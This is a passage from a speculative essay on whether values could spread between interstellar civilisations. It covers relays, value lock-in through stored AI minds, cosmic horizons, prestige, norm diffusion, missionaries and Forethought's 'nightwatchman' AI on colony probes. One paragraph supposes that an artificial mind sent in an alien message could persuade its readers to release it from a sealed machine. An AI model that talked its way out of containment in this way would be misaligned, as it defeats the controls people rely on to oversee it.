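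The relay figures assume that everyone forwards every message. If only a fraction *p* do so, the threshold rises by a factor of roughly 1/*p*. A threshold of 1.13 becomes about 2.3 if half forward messages, and exceeds the 2.75 benchmark if fewer than about two in five do. Those that forward messages may also edit them. If each relay left 95% of a moral teaching intact, only about 36% would remain after twenty relays, and the sender would probably not be alive to correct the mistakes.

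One-way contact can spread arguments more easily than norms. An argument can persuade a listener who is able to follow it, even if the civilisation that sent it has died out. But people follow a norm partly because they expect others to, and the receiver of a signal knows only how the sender behaved when the signal left. If the sender promised 10,000 years ago never to release self-replicating probes, the receiver can't tell whether the sender still keeps that promise, and the sender can't tell whether the receiver has made the same one.

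### Will the sender's values stay the same?

Hair's first civilisation would have to keep teaching the same values for millions of years. Otherwise, early and late recipients would learn different values from it, and the galaxy would still end up divided.

Colonies have a similar problem. Suppose a colony is a distance *d* from home, and its values take a time *D* to drift so far that it would no longer accept correction. News of the drift takes *d*/*c* to reach home, and the response takes as long to get back. Home can therefore correct the colony only if 2*d*/*c* is less than *D*, so the colony must be closer than *cD*/2. If values took 1,000 years to drift that far, home could correct colonies up to 500 light years away. If they took a million years, it could correct colonies anywhere in the galaxy. This estimate is generous because it assumes that home notices the drift at once and hasn't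 drifted itself.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) suggests that if a civilisation's values drifted far enough, it might count as having been replaced by one or more new civilisations. He leaves open whether this would usually be good or bad, but expects civilisations to take it into account and perhaps try to prevent it.

A civilisation might be able to keep its values from changing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work humans can, would make it possible to preserve values almost perfectly. The easiest part is storage, since a computer can keep several copies of a file and repair any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies independently had a 1% chance of an error in a particular digit between checks, the majority would be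 wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this would fall to about 0.001%.

If a civilisation stored its values as a written list, cases would soon arise that the writers hadn't foreseen. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest storing whole minds, such as detailed emulations of human brains, or AI systems that understand the values equally well. When a new question came up, the institution in charge could run a fresh copy of the mind and ask it. AI systems would then act on the answer and monitor one another for drift, and any that went wrong could be restored from a backup.

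The institution would also have to survive. The report argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This claim is mainly about technical feasibility, and the report doesn't say anyone is likely to build such an institution. The claim also depends on people learning to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given.

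Holden Karnofsky gave an earlier, more tentative version of this idea. His series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history relied on societies staying stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this one of the weakest parts of his argument and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy", supported only by some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a decade.

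If a stored mind starts afresh for every question, nobody can gradually corrupt it, but it can't learn from experience either. Suppose A stored such a mind before meeting any other civilisation, and a million years later has to decide how to treat B. A can brief a fresh copy on everything that has happened since, but if the copy concludes that A's values were wrong from the start, A must either ignore it, as a perfect lock-in would require, or let the values change.

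If lock-in works, distance matters much less for A's own colonies. A colony that left with its own copy of the archive and the machinery to enforce it would need no correction from home, so it could keep A's values even 50,000 light years away. But if A persuades B by radio, B's new values can still drift unless B chooses to lock them in or A sends something that can make B do so.

### The limit set by cosmic expansion

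Even a civilisation that lasted for ever and never changed its mind could reach only part of the universe. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside this limit the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe. A civilisation that exists now can affect Earth in future only if it is within the same distance of us. However, a civilisation up to 33 billion light years away could reach places that our descendants might also reach.

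About three galaxies slip out of our reach every year, but that is no reason to hurry. Waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies we can reach now, and Ord thinks even a small improvement in speed or safety could make up for the delay. Waiting a billion years would lose about 20%. Speed matters more than starting early, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Probes averaging 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light could, or about 20 million.

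Anyone who wants to hear back has a smaller range. A traveller at almost the speed of light could go out and return only from within about 8.2 billion light years, which contains about two billion galaxies. In about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will be out of reach. After that, nobody outside our Local Group of 55 galaxies will be able to threaten or help protect the values its inhabitants hold. Ord says an ambitious civilisation would have to set its outposts on a good course before then.

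Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much contact such a civilisation could have with its own colonies. If it expands in all directions at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the share of its final volume that can exchange at least *n* signals with home, counting each direction separately and starting with the colony's first report, is:

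1/(1 + *vn*)³

If a civilisation spread at half the speed of light, colonies in only about 30% of the volume it reached could ever report home, and colonies in only an eighth could report and receive an answer. If it spread at close to the speed of light, colonies in seven-eighths of the volume could never report home. Closer colonies could communicate much more. For example, one in the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about six million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 signals with us before the expansion of the universe cut it off.

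Olson assumes that no other civilisation blocks the expansion. If Hanson and colleagues are right about grabby civilisations, neighbours would usually stop an expanding civilisation long before it reached this horizon. At the density Ord uses, even a territory of 30 million galaxies, the top of Hanson and colleagues' range, would extend a little under two billion light years from home. If the civilisation expanded at half the speed of light, a colony on the edge of that territory could exchange about six signals with home before the end of time. Those signals could tell home that the colony existed, but they would hardly be enough to govern it.

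A civilisation that cares only about what happens on its home planet gains nothing from colonies that can never send anything back, not even information. One that wants music or happiness to exist everywhere still has a reason to found such colonies, although it will never learn whether they did what it hoped. Olson adds that expansion can continue even if values drift, because each colony needs only some reason of its own to settle the next galaxy. A civilisation could therefore fill billions of galaxies without its original values spreading very far.

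All these distances depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Ord notes that measurements fit this model to within about 10% but don't rule out the alternatives. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving any civilisation much less time. If the acceleration stopped, a signal might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies. An expanding civilisation would then eventually meet others on every side, however rare they were, and these neighbours would limit its territory.

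## Can example and persuasion carry values to another civilisation?

Suppose civilisation A follows a rule against self-replicating probes and hopes that civilisation B will adopt the same rule. B has to see what A does, understand it, believe that it helped A to succeed, and be able to do the same. If B had a 50% chance of completing each step once it had completed the previous ones, A's example would work about one time in sixteen.

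A rule of restraint is easy to copy, because anyone can refrain from building something, but it is hard to see, because a galaxy in which A holds back looks much like one without A. B could see a swarm of mirrors around a star from thousands of light years away, but it might not be able to build one, and it might not know whether A built the swarm for power or for worship. Even if B copied A's conduct perfectly, it might not have adopted A's values, since it could have its own reasons for doing the same thing.

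B also cannot easily tell which of A's customs made A successful. Humans have the same trouble with each other, and they often deal with it by copying much of what a successful person does.

### Why people copy the prestigious

*The evolution of prestige* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, tries to explain why people copy those whom others respect. A young hunter would like to learn from the best hunter in the camp, but when game is large and scattered, luck matters so much that a few trips won't show him who that is. He can more easily see whom everyone else watches, copies and defers to. If he defers to that person too, he can stay close and learn more. On this theory, natural selection favoured people who chose their models well and flattered them for access. The resulting tendency is called prestige-biased learning.

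People defer to a dominant person because they fear him, and to a prestigious one because they want to learn from him or share in what he provides. *The Big Man Mechanism*, which Henrich co-wrote, cites research on university sports teams that found no correlation between members' rankings in dominance and in prestige. Civilisation A would gain dominance over B by stationing a fleet in orbit, and prestige by providing a cure for B's diseases.

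Henrich and Gil-White thought that prestigious people have influence outside their own field. A civilisation trying to spread its values by example would depend on this, because the other civilisation would be copying its ethics out of admiration for its engineering.

It is less clear that prestige leads people to copy the right models. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it is hard to say convincingly whether prestige goes with skill. One team asked Tsimane villagers in the Bolivian Amazon to name their important men, and found that these men knew no more than others about medicinal plants. Another team found that the Tsimane respected good hunters, but that hunting skill brought no extra influence at village meetings. Schooling and fluent Spanish did, because contact with the outside world had changed which skills were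 useful. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, however, men with a reputation for hunting had better aim, pulled stronger bows and knew more animal calls, although their eyesight was no better.

Copying can also lead to more copying. *Formalising prestige bias* describes an experiment in which participants used how often others had copied someone as a guide to whom to copy. A's customs could spread through B in the same way, whether or not they benefited B.

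### Hanson's silent visitors

Robin Hanson's 2021 essay *UFOs* describes alien visitors who use prestige to spread a norm. He claims only that the story isn't crazy, not that it is true. It is useful here as a model even if it is false.

In his story, life begins on one planet by a rare accident, perhaps once in a million galaxies. A rock from that planet carries microbes to the cluster of newborn stars that includes the Sun, and they spread to many of the young planets. The stars then drift apart. Millions of years ago, life on one of the other planets produced a civilisation, which has since sought out the other stars from the cluster, including the Sun. It could have transformed the galaxy, but its strong central government enforces a rule against large visible changes.

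The visitors have a rule against expansion and want us to keep it too. They could kill or enslave us, but they value something about us that exists independently of them and would like us to comply voluntarily. They therefore seek the highest status among us. For a long time they stay close, briefly show us astonishing machines and do us no harm. We come to see them as very high-ranking members of our own tribe, work out what their rule is, and adopt it.

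The visitors don't talk to us because we would ask questions and hate some of the answers. Refusing to answer certain questions wouldn't help, because we would infer that those answers were bad. Their distant government may also worry that envoys who talked with us would adopt our way of thinking and start their own expansion.

The plan works only if all of these are true:

- The visitors want our compliance but won't force it.
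- We agree that they are here.
- We see them as the top of our own group and not as a rival one.
- We work out what their rule is.
- We copy the rule as well as their style.
- The species they visit has a status ladder and copies those at the top.

Hanson's argument relies on the visitors' reluctance to use force to explain why they haven't already used it. But the visitors enforce the rule on their own people, and that might frighten us into obeying it too. In a companion essay, *Would UFO Aliens Be Our Gods?*, Hanson says that we would be reluctant to resist their priorities visibly. If we held back out of fear, the visitors would be getting the obedience they were trying to avoid.

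The visitors also have to show themselves without revealing their technology or their bases. If they appear only briefly enough to protect those secrets, people can easily doubt that they are there. The companion essay doesn't address this difficulty because it starts from a world where there is already a general consensus that some UFOs are alien.

In polls Hanson reports, 81% of respondents said that a small nation should feel insulted if the United States ignored its request for a meeting, but only 36.6% said that we should feel insulted if UFO aliens refused to talk to us for another century. He infers that people already see the aliens as far above them, though respondents might equally have thought that aliens don't know our manners. Hanson expects some people to resent the visitors, and he thinks that being for or against them could become a main dividing line in politics. If so, the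 rule would probably become one party's policy, and the other might want to launch probes partly out of spite.

The rule is easier to work out than it sounds, because the visitors' presence shows that somebody exists and can travel, which makes restraint a likelier reason for the empty sky. However, the visitors have travelled in machines, so we might conclude that civilisations ought to send silent craft to inhabited planets. The visitors would then have taught us to launch probes.

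Hanson expects much of the copying to be superficial, such as a taste for smooth, shiny surfaces, hovering and silence. He also thinks we would become more willing to accept a world government, limit our expansion, slow our rate of innovation and ignore people we considered beneath us. Only some of these changes would serve the visitors' purpose. If they wanted us to keep one particular rule, telling us directly would be more reliable than showing us lights in the sky for a century, though it might offend us.

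### Do other species have status ladders?

Hanson says that social animals consistently have status ladders and that low-ranking animals tend to copy high-ranking ones. Biologists would mostly accept that these ladders exist. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues write in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (2025) that status affects influence and well-being in most social animals. Biologists agree less about the copying. Henrich and Gil-White thought that prestige was probably unique to humans, because it depends on learning from others very accurately.

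Chimpanzees may prefer to copy prestigious individuals. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (2010), Horner, Proctor and colleagues let chimpanzees watch two others solve the same foraging problem in different ways. The solutions were equally difficult and shown equally often, but the observers preferred the method of the older, higher-ranking chimpanzee, who also had a record of success. Because the same chimpanzee had all three advantages, the result doesn't show whether rank mattered more than age or past success.

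Chimpanzees are also among our closest relatives, whereas Hanson's visitors would share only microbial ancestors with us, and an independently evolved civilisation would not share even those. His story survives this objection because it only requires humans to have a status hierarchy, and the visitors have had time to study us. The method might fail on a species descended from solitary hunters, or on machines that judged every proposal on its merits. Copying success may be fairly common, since any civilisation must have some way of deciding whose discoveries to trust, but deference to whoever looks most impressive is more likely to be peculiar to animals like us.

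### How norms spread among states

Open persuasion has a better record on Earth than silent display. Political scientists often describe the spread of a norm among states as a life cycle. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. If enough do, it reaches a tipping point, and then other governments adopt it quickly because they want to belong and be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

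Votes for women followed this pattern. Twenty countries gave women the vote in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in New York State. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan place the tipping point at 1930, when about a third of the world's countries had given women the vote. Until then, every country that did so had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some acted without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them great powers, went first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

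The theory describes tipping points better than it predicts them. Nobody has a good account of why they occur, and the threshold of a third of all states is a rule of thumb drawn from a few successful campaigns. Many of the people who won votes for women campaigned just as hard against alcohol, but that norm never reached its tipping point. One explanation for why some norms spread and others fail is that norms protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm, or promising equal treatment, appeal to almost every culture. Richard Price disagrees, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many legal weapons and that the ban on them drew support from older prohibitions on poison.

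If Price is right, A would have to know B's history to persuade B. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women, which their listeners already condemned. A could not work out such a connection from a general theory of minds.

The campaign against landmines shows how far persuasion can go without the support of a powerful state. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and that December more than 120 signed a treaty, although the United States, Russia and China opposed it. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that this norm and the later one against cluster bombs gained support partly because great powers opposed them. The United States never joined the treaty, but it felt obliged to explain why it still needed mines in Korea, which suggests that it recognised the norm while declining to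 follow it.

The ban on anti-personnel mines has recently weakened. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty, which had 166 members until then, in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow within weeks. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations, which the treaty doesn't allow. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that members of parliament in Denmark, Norway and Sweden have also begun to call for withdrawal. Most members have stayed, but the ones that left are close to a large, armed neighbour that never accepted the ban. A civilisation that had been persuaded to give up probes might reconsider just as quickly if it found that its neighbour was building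 them.

Women's suffrage and the ban on landmines spread largely through persuasion, but both involved some pressure. Japan gave women the vote in 1945 under American occupation. More generally, governments back praise and blame with aid and sanctions, and bodies such as the World Bank have leverage over poor countries that campaigners don't have over rich ones.

The speed of these campaigns also depended on fast communication. If 90 civilisations occupied a region 10,000 light years across, some might not hear that a third of them had accepted a rule until 10,000 years later. By then, some of that third might have dropped it. A tipping point is easier to imagine within B, if B consists of many states that can watch each other.

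### How Christianity spread in the Pacific

Missionaries in the Pacific tried to change what people believed as well as how they behaved. They came from far away, and many had much better technology than their hosts. Joseph Watts and colleagues studied how quickly missionaries converted people in 70 Austronesian societies, which speak related languages and are scattered from Madagascar to the eastern Pacific. They measured how long it took to convert half of each society's population, then tested whether political hierarchy, social inequality or population size predicted that time.

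If Christianity spread from the top down, with chiefs converting and their people following, hierarchy would matter, whereas inequality would matter if it spread from the bottom up by appealing to the poor. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* (2018), societies with political leaders converted faster and larger populations converted more slowly, while inequality made no reliable difference. Half the population typically converted within 30 years, though this took anywhere from less than one year to 205.

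Related societies complicate this kind of study. Two islands settled by the same people might both have chiefs and both convert quickly because of some other custom they inherited. Watts and colleagues controlled for shared ancestry, using a family tree of languages, and for the distance between societies. *The spread of Christianity in Austronesian societies* (2019) reports that neither was statistically significant.

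Some societies converted much faster than others. Church Times' *Christianity in Pacific analysed* (2018) recounts that after a famine, all of Kapingamarangi, in Micronesia, converted peacefully within a year. The Kwaio of the Solomon Islands killed several missionaries. It took about 65 years for half of the Kwaio to convert, and about a third still have not. On Nias, in Indonesia, missionaries also worked for about 65 years before most people converted. One missionary succeeded by threatening to exclude the unrepentant from the Last Supper. Leaving someone out when sharing meat at a feast was a grave insult on Nias, so the threat meant far more there than it would have in Germany.

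Nearly every society in the study converted, so its results are better evidence of how fast persuasion works than of whether it works. It is also uncertain how much of the conversion was due to persuasion. Quentin Atkinson, one of the researchers, told RNZ's *How Christianity spread rapidly across the Pacific* that it is difficult to separate conversion completely from colonisation. He hoped that comparing many societies would average out differences in colonial strategy. That might make the comparison between large and small populations fair, but it can't show how many societies would have converted if no European power had been expanding nearby.

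Missionaries often won over chiefs with goods and access to trade. According to *Oceanic Religions*, an encyclopedia article on the missions, native leaders often converted to gain recognition from European powers, then bought firearms and used them to defeat their local enemies. Rival chiefs joined rival churches, and Catholic and Protestant converts fought each other in Samoa, Tonga and Fiji. Some islanders saw quick conversion as protection, since they could then accuse encroaching Europeans of breaking their own Christian principles. Chiefs in this position had reasons to convert, but those reasons had little to do with whether Christianity was true. They also risked losing something if they refused, and their subjects may have had even less choice.

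Open force sometimes backfired. The Scottish missionary John Paton fled a village in Vanuatu by night, then returned with a British warship and had the village shelled. The bombardment destroyed a few pigs and coconut trees, and *Oceanic Religions* says it set back conversion in the area by half a century.

Pressure doesn't explain everything, however. A history from MicSem, a Catholic research institute in Micronesia, says that colonial power supported the churches at first, but that Christianity's own appeal became a notable factor once they were established. Conversion also sped up over time, which Atkinson thinks may be partly because Pacific islanders had begun to convert their neighbours. This fits Heath's point that Christianity makes believers want to convert others. A might similarly do better to persuade a few members of B and let them persuade the rest.

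The converts did not adopt quite the same religion that the missionaries had brought. Melanesian soldiers who passed through the Suez Canal in 1915 had thought the Bible was a story, and they wrote home in surprise that its lands existed. If teachers who lived among their converts for decades could leave such a large misunderstanding uncorrected, a civilisation teaching by radio should expect larger ones.

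### Messages and archives

A civilisation that never expands can still leave something for others to find, as Hanson has also discussed. It might bury records on an airless moon, where nothing would erode them, or broadcast its history before it died. Whoever finds an archive can safely ignore it, so leaving one is among the gentlest forms of influence by the earlier tests for separating persuasion from conquest.

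The finders of an archive may well be stronger than the civilisation that wrote it, since they have travelled and its writers may have stayed at home. Greece and China both fell to conquerors who went on to absorb many of their norms, which suggests that the stronger side can still adopt the weaker side's values. But those conquerors lived among the people they had conquered, while the finders would only read the archive. An expanding civilisation that expects to meet others would have good reason to study it for what it reveals about alien minds, but could do so without adopting the values it describes. Historians read the inscriptions of Assyrian kings with great care without coming to share the kings' approval of flaying rebels.

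A civilisation that wants its message to persuade as well as inform has to guess what a stranger would find convincing. It might do best to give its reasons along with its conclusions, and to record its mistakes. A reader who can see those mistakes has more reason to trust the rest of the message.

Receiving a message may be riskier than sending one. The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued in 2018 that no precaution can guarantee that a complex message from space is safe. People could read a short text on paper, but they would need computers to interpret a long or intricate one, and it might contain a program that does harm when run. If the message contained an artificial mind, its readers could confine the mind to a sealed machine, but it might persuade one of them to let it out. Hippke and Learned still favoured reading such a message, because they thought the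 danger very small and the possible benefits large.

A message could also do harm that its sender didn't intend. Directions for a powerful source of energy might also be directions for a weapon, and A might no longer remember being a civilisation that would use them that way. A radio broadcast makes this worse because anyone with a suitable antenna can receive it. Even if one of B's governments destroyed its own copy, it could still be harmed by what a less careful government did with the message.

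### Could anyone refuse a superintelligence's arguments?

A mature, superintelligent civilisation (A) might understand another civilisation (B) so well that it could find words to convince B of almost anything. B could refuse without being harmed for it, but A would know in advance that B would agree. If so, persuasion may leave B no more real choice than a threat would, however polite A is.

The best reply is that a predictable choice can still be real. A teacher who proves to a class that there is no largest prime number knows that attentive students will accept it, but they still accept it freely. She could not have used an honest proof to convince them of the opposite. Likewise, if A's methods work only when the evidence supports A, then B is responding to the evidence even if A is much cleverer, but if the same methods could have convinced B of the opposite, its agreement shows only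 that A is good at persuading.

B could test this by dividing some of its citizens at random into two groups and asking A to argue for the rule against probes to one group and against it to the other. If 95% of each group then agreed with whatever it had heard, B should give A's arguments very little weight. If 95% of each group favoured the rule, the reasons would seem to have mattered more than the advocate. A could cheat by deliberately arguing one side badly, so B would want a different advocate for that side, but it may not know anyone else as capable.

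Silence wouldn't solve A's problem either, because a mind that can choose the most persuasive argument can also choose the most persuasive display, as Hanson's visitors try to do.

The reply is weaker for values than for facts, because B can count copying errors in a laboratory but can't determine by experiment whether an untouched galaxy is better than a full one. Even if A described both as accurately as possible, it could still determine B's choice by describing one of them first. A could reduce its influence by making only claims that B can check and leaving B to debate the rest for a few centuries, although B might launch its probes in the meantime.

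## Can shared infrastructure carry norms without conquest?

A civilisation that builds something useful also decides how others have to use it. Suppose civilisation A runs a chain of radio relays across a thousand light years, and the relays carry only messages in A's format. Civilisation B adopts the format because it wants to talk to everyone who already uses it. A hasn't argued for the format or threatened anyone.

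How much pressure A can put on B this way depends on what A builds. Open systems serve anyone, like a relay that forwards every message it receives or a public library of star maps. Members-only systems serve those who keep certain rules, and A cuts off anyone who breaks them. Self-enforcing systems prevent people from breaking the rules, as a speed limiter does in a lorry.

Even an open system can establish a norm. In 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a prime meridian, the line from which longitude is measured. Ships carrying nearly three-quarters of the world's tonnage already used charts based on Greenwich, and most delegates voted for it. France abstained and kept Paris time until 1911, when it redefined its legal time as Paris time minus nine minutes and twenty-one seconds, which is Greenwich time. The French then followed the same norm as the British without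 having come to value anything British.

*Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) looks for lessons for future settlements in two more such networks, the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union. Nearly every country belongs to both, including bitter enemies. This is possible because the rules cover radio frequencies and postage and leave most domestic politics alone.

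### The cost of staying outside

In *Network Power* (2008), the political theorist David Singh Grewal explains how a standard can become dominant without anyone imposing it. The more people use a standard, the more useful it is to each of them, so a standard that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Eventually, people who preferred a different one have to switch or be cut off from those who use the dominant standard.

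Suppose B has 100 possible partners and gains 1 unit from each one it can talk to. It gains another 20 from using its old standard, which suits the way its people think. While all 100 partners use the old standard, B gets 120. Then A's network opens and B's partners start to leave. B does better to stay until 60 have left, when either standard would give it 60. After that B should switch too, and once everyone has switched it gets 100. It has lost 20 units, but it would have lost 100 by holding out alone. Nobody threatened B, and each of its partners left for a good reason, but B can no longer refuse without ending up much worse off than if A had never come.

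Grewal asks how easily newcomers can join a network, whether people can use it alongside other standards, and whether its members can revise it. B would benefit most from being able to use A's network alongside its old standard. If A's relays accepted translated messages, and translation reduced the value of each contact by a tenth, B would get 110 by keeping its old standard, more than it would get by switching. A builder that wants to connect others without changing them can therefore provide translators.

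In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a related process she called the Brussels effect. A company that sells in the European Union has to follow EU rules there. If those rules are stricter than the rules elsewhere, the company follows them everywhere when that costs less than running two versions of its product. Its home government may later adopt the rules, because local companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford thinks this works only if the market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, the customers can't easily move elsewhere, and the company can't cheaply divide its business.

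The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, influenced websites abroad as well. Christian Peukert and three colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before that date to six months after it. Websites cut back their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and tracking firms, even when the law didn't bind them. The study also found that Google, which the EU often tries to restrain, gained market share because it lost less business than its smaller rivals.

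This would be harder to reproduce between stars. If A and B exchange only information, B can easily use A's format for communication and live as it likes at home. A could make a ban on self-replicating probes a condition of membership, but it would have to detect violations. If B lived 500 light years away and broke the ban, A would not learn of this for at least 500 years, and its order to cut B off would take another 500 to reach the relays near B, so B would keep its membership for at least a thousand years after the violation. A could avoid the delay by letting the nearest relay cut B off automatically, but B would then be living next to a machine that enforced A's rules without anyone's approval.

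### Rules for the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is open to every country, and more than a hundred have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Its members agree not to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, not to station nuclear weapons in space, and to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes. In *Why current space race could turn fatal if we don't agree on new rules*, the space lawyer Cassandra Steer suggests viewing the treaty as a constitution that sets out lasting principles and leaves the detailed rules to lower-level agreements, which states can change more easily.

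Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the treaty forbids only states or everyone to appropriate things in space, and whether a company may own the ore it digs up. The US government has argued for ownership on economic grounds. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) estimated that stronger property rights and other presidential measures could double private investment in space within eight years.

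In October 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which support the American side of this dispute. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) lists ten principles, most of them uncontroversial, such as openness, emergency help, releasing scientific data and limiting orbital debris. The Accords are non-binding and apply only to governments' civil activities. But signatories affirm that extracting resources doesn't in itself amount to claiming territory, and they accept "safety zones" around lunar operations, which others should not enter without coordinating. Hindustan Times' *Artemis II* (2026) quotes Steer's view that the United States is "trying to carve out a loophole" in the treaty. The Accords describe the zones as temporary, but a zone around a mine could last for decades.

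The Accords have spread quickly. Nineteen countries joined in 2024 alone, according to Payload's *The Artemis Accords by the numbers*. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, as Shaw reports in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). Although the Accords look like a members-only system when NASA (2026) tells new signatories that joining creates opportunities to explore the Moon with the agency, countries can sign without having a space programme, and signing doesn't make them part of the Artemis missions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026).

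Joining, then, requires almost nothing of many signatories and brings them little beyond goodwill. Their motives may resemble those of the poor countries that ratified welfare rights they couldn't afford to provide. But their signatures matter, because lawyers interpret treaties partly by how the members behave. If most spacefaring countries treat lunar mining as legal for long enough, the others will find it harder to argue that the treaty forbids it. Nobody has yet asked a signatory to give up something valuable to keep its word, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many would.

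Russia and China have not signed the Artemis Accords. A Guardian editorial, reprinted by the Lewistown Sentinel (2025), presents them as defending space as common property against Western land grabs. They also have practical reasons to stay out. In 2020, the head of Russia's space agency complained that NASA's planned lunar station was too centred on the United States. A 2011 US law restricts NASA from working directly with China, so China would gain very little by signing. The two countries are planning their own lunar base and recruiting partners for it. Thailand has joined both camps, since neither requires its members to shun the other.

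The Accords deal with conduct more than values. President Trump went further on 3 November 2026, pledging in a declaration to carry faith, freedom and individual liberty into an "interplanetary civilization". Dinner (2026) reports in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the declaration also asserted Americans' right to settle the solar system under US law, but created no programme and gave federal agencies no instructions.

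Control of launches would give the United States more leverage than any declaration. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Forethought's interview with the researcher Avi Parrack, considers why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. It also considers whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the country to build the capability to break deterrence but not use it. The United States would still dominate its rivals, because they would depend on its restraint.

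### Rules that expire

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, shows how a dominant builder can get others to join without making its advantage permanent. In 1964, only the United States could build such a system, and other countries worried that rules written then would always favour the Americans. So the founders signed interim agreements and committed themselves to negotiating permanent ones within a few years. In the meantime, an American company, Comsat, managed the system and held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's votes at 40% and gradually moved management to Intelsat's own staff.

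The United States could start immediately, and its partners could expect a larger say once they knew more about satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival network, Intersputnik. Forethought's work on the long-term future similarly recommends making new global arrangements "explicitly temporary".

Intelsat's deadline worked partly because its members could all meet in one room and the United States still wanted their cooperation when the deadline came. A civilisation that sends its rules to other stars could also promise to revise them, but if its machines had complete control by the time the revision was due, those living under the rules would have nothing to bargain with.

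### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes about the most extreme form of self-enforcing infrastructure possible. The title refers to Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only functions are to enforce contracts, protect property and defend its citizens. The article is about how anyone could provide even that much government between stars.

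Ordinary punishment would come too late. If one group conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A radio signal would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star.

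One answer would be to let every colony govern itself, and this might be fairly safe if colonies could easily defend themselves. But a single colony could still waste enormous resources racing to claim stars, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or perhaps trigger a disaster that spread to everyone else. Suppose people settle 10¹⁵ star systems and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong. About a thousand of them would. Forethought therefore wants to prevent violations instead of punishing them:

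1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. Forethought might delay the launches until people have thought carefully about its rules. Slow probes, or ones that can't replicate, might not need one.
2. At its destination, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over the colony. It watches heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its purpose or can't interfere with it.
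3. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and it stops launches that break rules against wasteful racing.
4. It enforces a narrow code, under which nobody may violate others' property rights, endanger the universe or create astronomical suffering. Otherwise the colonists live as they like.
5. It can enforce contracts between distant parties who ask it to. It might also collect taxes for shared purposes, such as research or defence against aliens.
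6. It accepts changes to its code from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote, or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.
7. It may eventually switch itself off.

The contracts would make new kinds of trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his computers with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. Earl can't see what Andy's computers are doing, so if Andy cheats, Earl may find out two million years later, after keeping his side of the deal the whole time. With a nightwatchman in each galaxy, neither party would have to trust the other.

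Updating the code would be much slower than enforcing it. If Earth proposed a change to a colony 50,000 light years away, the proposal, the colony's votes and the result would each take 50,000 years to arrive. The electorate would have changed completely during those 150,000 years. As the universe expands, some colonies will stop receiving messages and will have to keep the code they have. Forethought hopes that people will discover most of the dangers before they leave the solar system, so that the nightwatchmen seldom need new instructions.

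### Whose property would it protect?

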